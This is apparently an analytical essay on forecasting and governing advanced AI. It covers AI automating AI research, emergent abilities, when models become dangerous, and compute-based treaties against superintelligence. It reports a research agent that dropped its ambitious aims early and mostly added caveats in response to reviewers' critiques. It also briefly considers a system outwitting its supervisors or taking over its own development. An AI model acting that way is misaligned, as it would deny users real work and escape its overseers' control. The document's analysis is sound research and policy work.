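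These results come from networks of at most 29 million parameters, and the long extrapolation depends on how well Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale. The results also stop at 2023, before the boom in reinforcement learning. But the method has an advantage over the 2024 study, which relied on published models. Those models got bigger and used newer methods at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. At the very least, we shouldn't assume that a student's computer gets a thousandfold reduction in computing needs because the largest developers did.

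Better methods can also be hard to discover with little compute. If the transformer's advantage is small in small tests, a researcher who can run only small tests may never notice it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and check.

### How quickly others catch up

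People who can't afford to develop a leading model can often wait for an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, models that run on a personal computer were close enough behind the leading models that any new ability was likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

This lag is measured by test scores, and an open model that matches last year's leader on tests may still be worse at long or unusual jobs. Somebody also had to pay to train it, but only once. After that, people who could never afford to train such a model can still use it.

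The leaders also do some of the followers' work unintentionally, because developers can train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. In its prospectus, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include rival developers. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33 billion, so their share would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

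The first company to reach a given ability pays far more than the ones that follow. This only partly supports the view that incentives will bring about strong AI, because distillation and open weights spread abilities that already exist, and someone still has to pay the high price of building the first strong AI system.

### Whether AI can do the research

The human work required could fall much faster if AI did the research. Anthropic has published several measures of this. In September 2026, according to Mint, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. This doesn't mean Anthropic's research is moving 45 times as fast, because testing one good idea may now produce a great deal of code.

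A more direct measure is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads". Anthropic reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. But it used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised.

In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern is a good comparison because someone else decides what an intern works on and judges the results.

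For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made them public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's research question, without its method or results. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for chips and full internet access. The original researchers then graded what it wrote as they would grade a conference paper.

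The agent did all the engineering without help, but both papers were bad, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. It had proposed ideas much like the researchers' own, then dismissed them after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. Both times it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and it finished with more than half its model budget unspent. It also had other AI systems review its drafts over dozens of rounds, and they never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

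Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result. Still, these were only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Anthropic has released stronger models since. But the test avoids a weakness of earlier successes, in which developers sent AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review. A developer can submit many papers and mention only those accepted, and acceptance is partly luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

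The company figures and this test are compatible. AI research includes plenty of work that a program can check, such as making code run faster, and agents are very good at it. It also involves plenty of decisions about what is worth doing or when to start again, which agents handle much worse.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without setting off a runaway process. Good's argument about the ultraintelligent machine takes the runaway for granted, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. In a simplified form, their condition is

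$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times u \times s > 1$$

- $g_A/g_R$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort (staff and research compute combined). Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- $s$ is how many points of capability a model gains when algorithms improve. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, it is about 6.5 points each time efficiency rises 2.7-fold.
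- $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point of capability.

The condition then becomes $u > 1/6.5$, or about 15% more research effort per point. One point is Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7.

To estimate $u$, they note that Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from February 2025, when AI gave researchers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

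$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

or 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The whole product is then about 0.56. In this model, an improvement of 1% in algorithms leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, which adds up to about 2.3% and stops. AI would be speeding up its own development, but people would still have to keep adding researchers and chips.

The conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and in a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would make $u$ about 4%. But their table of estimates also includes one of tenfold algorithmic progress a year. If research effort still triples, $g_A/g_R$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. They also expect $u$ to rise as models improve. The loop probably wasn't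 self-sustaining in 2026, but nobody outside the companies has the data to be sure.

Acceleration could also begin and then stall. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute by a factor of 100, the total falls only from 100 units to 50.5. Or AI might improve quickly at tasks a program can score, including much of its own engineering, without getting much better at work such as running a hospital.

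### What remains if people aren't needed

If AI learns to do all of AI research, the number of skilled people will no longer limit progress. Strong AI would then not depend, as Drago hopes it does, on a few thousand researchers who could refuse to build it. The work would still cost money, because automated researchers run on chips, but some of the spending would shift from salaries to electricity. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

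Researchers disagree about how much chips and power would then hold things back. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if better software alone can keep the loop going, limits on hardware won't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Gundlach and colleagues' results point the other way, and Cunningham and colleagues illustrate why with an extreme case:

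$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ is larger than $T$, better algorithms do not raise $C$ until someone builds more data centres.

They also raise a good objection to relying on this. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were buying more chips every year and had little need for anything else. A million automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well at smaller scale, though nobody knows whether such methods exist.

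In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of its business plan. He also reads Anthropic as warning that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. On this reading, Anthropic is deliberately putting great effort into AI that would make its own development work unnecessary.

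## How far the arrival of new abilities can be predicted

Even if AI does all the research, somebody still has to buy chips and find electricity to run them. Outsiders can often see this coming years ahead, because a data centre needs a site and a power connection long before anyone trains a model in it. But neither the size of a training run nor the average error that a scaling law predicts for it shows which abilities the model will have. How serious this problem is depends partly on whether abilities really arrive in sudden jumps or only seem to.

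### Sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody can predict such an ability by extending the smaller models' results, because those results are flat. The paper's examples include GPT-3's addition and MMLU, the exam questions in 57 subjects on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. On MMLU, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) counts 137 abilities on the full list.

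Even a model's own developers can misjudge what more scale will do. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers, Brown and colleagues, suspected that the network's design or training objective was at fault. They suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which had much the same design as GPT-3 but used about eight times the compute, and it beat chance.

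Wei and colleagues added that the model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. A smaller model trained on better data may gain the same ability, so a threshold found for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer of $L$ tokens counts only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, then

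$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

| Chance that each token is right | Tokens right out of 10, on average | Whole 10-token answer right | Whole 50-token answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 80% | 8 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 61% |

When the model improves from 60% to 80% per token, its score on ten-token answers rises by only 10 percentage points. The next improvement, from 80% to 99%, is slightly smaller but raises the score by about 80 points. On 50-token answers, a researcher would see almost nothing until the model was nearly perfect at each token. (Errors in real answers aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula gives roughly the right pattern.)

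Researchers tested GPT-3 and its smaller relatives on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size. When they gave the models enough questions, every model in the family scored above chance. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so a researcher using a short test can easily conclude that it can't add.

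Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the jumps that Wei had identified there appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's first choice is the right option. They also produced jumps on purpose in image networks, which hadn't been known for sudden abilities. A small network seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct pictures abruptly when they counted only reconstructions whose error fell below a cutoff.

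Predicting an ability by the method of Schaeffer and colleagues requires choosing the task beforehand and finding a gradual measure of it. Nobody has such a measure for strong AI as a whole, so their work doesn't support the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which appeared in a Stanford HAI article about it. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that language models never gain abilities suddenly. A year later, Schaeffer also worked on *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which starts from the fact that developers can predict average error well and specific abilities much less well.

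### Tasks with no partial credit

Some useful tasks are all or nothing. A payment with nine of the ten digits of the account number right goes to the wrong person, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For these tasks, raising the success rate on the whole task from 11% to 90% changes what people can use a model for, even if the success rate per token has risen smoothly. Havlík makes the related point that the dispute depends on what counts as mastering a task as well as on the mathematics of the score.

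This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the jumps are unimportant, but a weaker one to Schaeffer's claim about prediction. Even if a jump is real, a forecaster who knows the success rate per token can calculate roughly when whole answers will start to come out right.

Jumps that still appear under a gradual score are harder for Schaeffer to explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, at many points in training. They recorded the probability each model gave to the right answer, so a model could get credit for being less wrong. Scores still began to improve only after the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

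They therefore proposed tying emergence to loss instead of size. This would help forecasters, because developers can predict loss. But someone still has to find the loss at which each ability appears, which usually means training a model that has already passed that point.

### Predicting scores before training

In its best-known forecast of this kind, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code that wasn't in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it made the prediction shortly after the main run began, using a scaling law fitted to smaller models trained by the same method, the largest of which used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate, but it was about average error, and a customer who wants to know whether a model can do a job needs a prediction about tasks.

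*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) follows the GPT-4 report in fitting a similar law to the rate at which models solve problems:

$$-\log(\text{pass rate}) = E_0 + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $C$ is pretraining compute, and $E_0$, $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. As a made-up example, if $E_0 = 0$, $\alpha = 0.3$ and the last term is 3 for today's model, the model solves 5% of the problems. It would solve 22% with ten times the compute and 47% with a hundred times. A correctly fitted law would predict this rise, though it might surprise somebody who only had results from models that solve almost nothing.

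It is hard to know when a law like this applies. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether the score on each followed a simple curve as the model's average error fell. Only 18 of them (39%) did. On some of the other 28 tasks, better models did worse, and on others their scores rose and then fell. The rest showed no trend, too much noise, or a sudden jump.

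Small details of the experiment also mattered. Results on one multiple-choice test of common sense went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used different models and more answer choices. Lourie and colleagues found that measuring average error on computer code instead of ordinary web text could reverse the comparison between two sets of training data.

The 39% figure comes from one list of tasks and one set of models, so we shouldn't treat it as the share of all abilities that people can predict. Lourie and colleagues also think better methods might make such predictions more reliable. But a forecaster can't assume that performance on a task will follow a predictable curve just because average error does.

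### Identical models that learn different things

Most of these studies train one model at each size. Before training, a program fills the network with random numbers and shuffles the data. A number called the seed determines both, and developers usually treat the choice of seed as unimportant.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the random seed used in training can determine whether a model gains an ability at all. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their seeds. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models got larger.

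A gradual rise in the chance that a model learns an ability can look like a jump to a researcher who trains only one model at each size. Suppose the chance is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. A researcher who trains one of each has a 32% chance of seeing the ability in the medium and large models but not the small one, and a 32% chance of seeing it only in the large one. There is also a 20% chance that a larger model will lack the ability when a smaller one has it. Each model in this example either has the ability or lacks it, so the jump is real, but the size at which it occurs depends partly on luck.

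There was also a true minimum size. Networks with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide Zhao and colleagues made them.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost far too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took an existing Qwen model with half a billion parameters, replaced part of its top layer with random numbers and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored almost nothing. At 10% the models split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored at about the level of guessing or better. A model three times as large reached that level at 10%.

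The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a gradual score, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause them. However, the ability that these models gained or missed was mostly answering multiple-choice questions in the right format, which is very different from being able to break into a bank.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the mechanism behind new abilities. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models at each size that were trained from different random seeds. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, which it had to supply. Every model at the two largest sizes learned to do this. At smaller sizes,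 some never did, and the others learned it at very different times.

In the run that Baherwani and colleagues show in detail, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same point, there were changes in some of the network's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. The researchers took the selections made by up to 16 heads just after the jump and copied them into the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had nearly everything it needed except the right selections.

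These models are thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, so we can't be sure that the leading ones behave the same way. The larger Pythia models were also more reliable, which suggests that luck matters little for abilities a model can learn easily. It should matter most for abilities that a model can only just learn, which are the ones forecasters most want to predict. When a final training run costs over $1 billion, a developer won't repeat it 80 times to measure how much the resulting abilities vary.

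### Cheap experiments

People who can't afford large models may still be able to study how models scale. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws for average error hold even for models with 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one chip. Other researchers had failed to find reliable laws at that size, mainly because, according to the paper, they hadn't tried enough training settings, such as how far each step moves the parameters.

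With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, the new experiments showed no usable law either. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate when extended to a model of 268 million parameters. Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings, as the share of randomly chosen settings that gave an error close to the best possible rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

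This helps a university check a developer's claims about a new method. But small errors grow when anyone extends the law much further, and the law still predicts only average error. To link average error to abilities, Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data to the same error have the same abilities. Zhao's experiments give some reason to doubt this, because the Qwen models' average error on their training text formed one smooth group while their MMLU results split into separate groups. Even if the assumption is true, we can only use it to infer that two models have the same abilities, not what those abilities are.

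### Trends across many tasks

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by tracking average performance over many tasks. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

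If the horizon keeps doubling every $T$ days, then after $t$ days it will be

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/T}$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon at the start. Five doublings from 320 minutes would give about 170 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. METR's doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, which puts this about 15 months after Opus 4.5. Over the whole series since 2019 the doubling time was about 196 days, which puts it about 32 months after. Both forecasts use the same measurements, and a forecaster has to decide how much of the past to count.

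In 2026 some models became hard to measure. To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are long enough for the model to fail. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could only say that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it calls measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. Making longer tasks is slow, partly because a skilled person has to do each one to show how long it takes. So we can't say whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed down for the models that people most need to understand.

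Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has lasted better, because Epoch AI can add harder tests to it as models improve. The best score was 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using data up to December 2025, put the recent pace at about 15 points a year. If we start from GPT-5 and extend that pace for 13 months, we get

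$$150 + 15 \times \frac{13}{12} \approx 166$$

This is only a point below the real result, though the test isn't completely fair because Epoch AI knew GPT-5's score when it estimated the pace. The same analysis found that progress had been about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. A forecaster who used the older pace of about 8 points a year would have expected a score of about 159, which is too low by roughly the gap between o1 and GPT-5. A trend line is very useful until the pace changes, but it doesn't show when that will happen.

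### The record of expert panels

Experts have recently underestimated how well AI would score on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and from people with a strong forecasting record, said in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts might in principle do better than a trend line, because they know about chip shortages or new methods that haven't yet affected the scores.

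The experts may not be equally wrong about strong AI. Developers can train for a known test, and a model may get much better at exam questions without becoming much more useful in an office. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the skilled forecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. It sets a high standard, requiring the AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a different standard, and its users' forecast in July 2026 for the first general AI system was October 2032.

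Some of the gap between 2032 and 2050 comes from the definitions, and some from real disagreement. Experts who have underestimated test results should probably make their dates a little earlier, but they can't work out how much earlier from those mistakes. Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions, some too early and others, like Brooks's "centuries", too late. The dates are best treated as a measure of how uncertain people are.

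### When a system becomes dangerous

A forecaster can correctly predict that models will improve without knowing when one will become dangerous. Anthropic seems to have been in this position before it tested Mythos Preview's attacking skills.

Dangerous tasks, like a ten-token answer, often succeed only if every step is right, so a modest gain in reliability at each step could turn a model that poses little threat into a serious weapon. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps, all of which must work. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1.2% of attempts. At 90% per step it will succeed in about 12%, and at 99% in about 82%.

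A model's success rate on a single attempt isn't enough to show whether it is dangerous either. If failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed, an attacker can run the weakest of these models 100 times and have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the same model may be nearly harmless. When a model becomes dangerous therefore depends on who can use it, how well its targets protect themselves, and how much effort and risk each attempt involves. Tests of the model alone can't measure these factors because they aren't properties of the model.

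People can also discover an ability after training, as they did when a reworded prompt made PaLM much better at translating. A developer that tests a dangerous ability with a poor prompt could likewise underestimate it before releasing the model.

Superintelligence is even harder to forecast, because nobody has built it and so nobody knows what it would score. Even if Epoch AI predicted next year's best score to within a point, it might not know whether a system with that score could take over its own development or outwit the people supervising it.

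## Whether the need for large inputs makes superintelligence preventable

Even if nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous, governments could limit how large any model gets. The usual case for thinking that they could ban superintelligence runs like this:

1. Anyone who wants to build superintelligence will have to train models on thousands of advanced chips.
2. Only a few companies can make those chips, so governments can find out who buys them.
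3. Data centres with thousands of chips are large and use a lot of power, so outsiders can find them.
4. Governments could therefore check whether anybody was training a model above an agreed size.
5. If they could check, they could agree on a ban and enforce it.

The first four steps are mostly about technology, and they hold fairly well at present. The fifth also depends on what governments want.

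### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

People can copy and share datasets, algorithms and trained models, but a chip can be in only one place at a time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for controlling compute on this difference. Outsiders can detect large-scale training, sellers can refuse to supply chips, regulators can measure computing power, and a handful of firms dominate the supply chain.

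Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly to designs by Nvidia. TSMC prints the circuits with a kind of lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Miotti adds that the largest data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite pictures to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

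A satellite picture can't show whether the chips inside a building are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Finding out requires reliable records or access to the machines. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of chips, compulsory reports from cloud companies and physical limits on how many chips can work together. They say that some such ideas are already being tested, while others need basic research. They also warn that badly designed controls could expose trade secrets, invade people's privacy and concentrate power. Several members of the group were OpenAI employees, and the members disagreed about which controls would be desirable.

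### What a treaty would forbid

MIRI's researchers have turned the argument into a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country. It would apply these rules:

| Compute used in training | Rule |
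|---|---|
| Less than $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| More than $10^{24}$ FLOP | Forbidden |

Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored building. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 has the same peak speed as the H800 in the earlier cost example, so at a quarter of that speed, 16 of them would reach the upper limit in

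$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.25} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds}$$

or about eight years. They would reach the lower limit in about a month. The owner of a small cluster could therefore break the rule on approval fairly easily, but would need great patience to break the ban.

Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the upper limit allows, and DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute would make a model dangerous, and because they want to stop before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. Their treaty is therefore meant to prevent strong AI as well as superintelligence. People could keep using existing models.

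Police and intelligence agencies would use sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers to find the chips that companies already own. Factories would account for new chips. Inspectors would have continuous access to data centres, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring for the chips. A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions, then other measures to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues don't specify these measures, but they mention past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

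The restrictions would last until researchers had solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. That could take decades. Scher and colleagues thought the plan would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but admitted that the political will didn't exist.

### Better methods and ordinary research

A limit on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a model trained at the upper limit will match one trained today with 500 times as much after

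$$\frac{\ln 500}{\ln 3} \approx 5.7 \text{ years}$$

At a sixfold fall it would take about three and a half years. (It would take longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that small developers get much less of the benefit.)

To address this, the draft would also have governments forbid research that makes general models more capable, with exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for authorities to interview. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

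This part of the plan is much less convincing than the controls on chips. Ordinary AI work advances the same methods, so an engineer who makes a translation program cheaper to train may also have found a way to make a general model cheaper, and she can write the idea down without a data centre. A regulator watching the development of the transformer on 64 chips in 2017 would have had little reason to think that a better way of translating German could lead to something dangerous.

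Existing models are a further problem. Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained an AI that can do a large part of AI research, governments will have to control how people use it as well as how they train its successors. That would take much more intrusive inspections. In 2026 OpenAI's agents were already doing much of the company's engineering, so a government that adopted the draft now might soon need the controls that the draft was written to avoid.

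If research continued anyway, the ban would eventually have to cover small computers. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting these from any controls to protect ordinary users. Scher and colleagues agree that governments shouldn't monitor home computers, and doubt that governments could. These objections are a reason to restrict research early, but they don't make restrictions on research easier to enforce.

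### Scattered training and chips already sold

A developer might try to get round the 16-chip limit by connecting many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would cost about $50 million and could reach the upper limit in about a month, if the connections between them didn't slow the work.

At present, spreading chips across many sites does slow training, and Sastry and colleagues give this as the reason that developers usually put their chips in one place. But the obstacle is getting smaller. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, already above the draft treaty's lower limit. Secrecy might be harder than the engineering. Somebody would have to obtain 1,600 chips without attracting attention, and each of the hundred sites would have employees,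 neighbours or an electricity company that might notice something.

The chips already in use are a bigger difficulty, because companies own the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Even if inspectors found 99.9% of them, the other 20,000, gathered in one building and running at a quarter of their peak speed, would reach the upper limit in a little over two days. They could match Grok 4's training run in just over three years. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on tracking down old chips instead of waiting for monitored new ones to outnumber them, because the number of hidden chips matters even if they are a small share of the total.

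Hiding 20,000 working chips would be hard because they would draw tens of megawatts. A government could hide them more easily than a company could. It could also leave the treaty openly, expel the inspectors and start training in its existing data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips and the factories might give other countries a decade to respond. They chose the riskier option of keeping them so that people could continue to use today's AI, and they rely on the threat of enforcement to deter countries from leaving.

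### Why each country might go ahead

The economist Kaushik Basu, formerly of the World Bank, doubts that a pause or a ban would work if each company acted in its own interest, and says that rivalry between countries creates the same problem. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. With made-up scores for our own country, it looks like this:

| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
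| We stop | 3 | 1 |
| We build | 4 | 2 |

Each country scores one point more by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had stopped.

These scores leave out the danger that made people want to stop. Suppose that if anyone builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs every country 10 points and leaves nobody with any gains. Building alone is now worth $0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 10 = 2.6$, and the table becomes:

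| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 3 | −0.1 |
| We build | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Now we do better by stopping if the rival stops too, and with these scores that is true for any risk above 1 in 14. The agreement can still collapse, because a country that expects its rival to build will want to build as well. But inspections that reassure both sides might be enough to preserve it. In the first version, the agreement would also need penalties for cheating.

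Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made a similar point in her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". She thought people were too quick to call AI development an arms race, since it makes little sense to race towards something that would kill the winner. In the simple models she tried, it wasn't obvious whether a competitor should speed up or slow down.

The argument works only on leaders who believe in the danger. A government that puts the risk at 1% is still in the first situation. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has said he believes AI will "always remain under human control", and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's essay on pacing AI by complaining about "fearmongering".

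Basu thinks the United States should seek an agreement with China but needn't rush ahead if it can't get one. He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when it had a monopoly, and that restraint began after others had them too. The comparison is reasonable if the danger is that people will use AI as a weapon, but not if it is that they will lose control of AI, because a second superintelligence wouldn't deter that and would add another chance of disaster.

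Only a few governments need to agree at first. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, by the diplomacy organiser Nicolas Miailhe, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced a ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

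### What earlier restraint achieved

Grace also argued that people have slowed or given up many valuable technologies, often without a treaty. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize reply that restraint only delays a technology with a large, quick advantage. Both sides appeal to much the same history:

| Technology | What people restrained | For how long | Incentive to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Producing cloned babies, which many countries forbid | About 30 years since the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep | Weak, since a clone takes decades to grow up |
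| Nuclear power | Building reactors in the United States | About 35 years from the late 1970s with no new construction starts | Moderate, since coal and gas were available |
| Nuclear weapons | Their spread to more countries, and their use in war | Since 1970 under the main treaty; no use in war since 1945 | Very strong for a country that fears attack |
| Biological weapons | Developing or possessing them | Since 1975 under a treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on a large scale | Fairly weak for a major power, since they are hard to aim and can infect its own people |

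Past restraint on human cloning and nuclear power is little evidence that strong AI can be prevented. Barnett and colleagues say that a country with cloned citizens would wait decades, perhaps centuries, for any real competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is a weak test. Strong AI could benefit its owner within months. The restraint on nuclear power was only local, and France went on to get most of its electricity from reactors.

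Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, because building them takes rare materials and large factories. Barnett and colleagues are only half right to treat them as proof that restraint fails when the advantage is overwhelming. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are still only nine, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built. Many rich countries could have made their own and chose not to, partly because an ally protected them or because inspectors would have caught them.

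Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries has been very valuable. Whether a similar limit would count as success for AI depends on how many builders of superintelligence the world could survive. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe, as Scher and colleagues believe, a treaty that limited the number of builders to nine would not be enough to prevent one.

The treaty on biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme after signing it. A promise to stop dangerous AI research would be about as hard to check, because laboratories doing forbidden work look much like those doing permitted work.

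Barnett and colleagues give more examples of failed restrictions. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. Each restriction failed to contain information, which people could copy. These cases are good reasons to expect algorithms and trained models to spread despite restrictions too, but nobody has smuggled out the ability to make ASML's machines this way.

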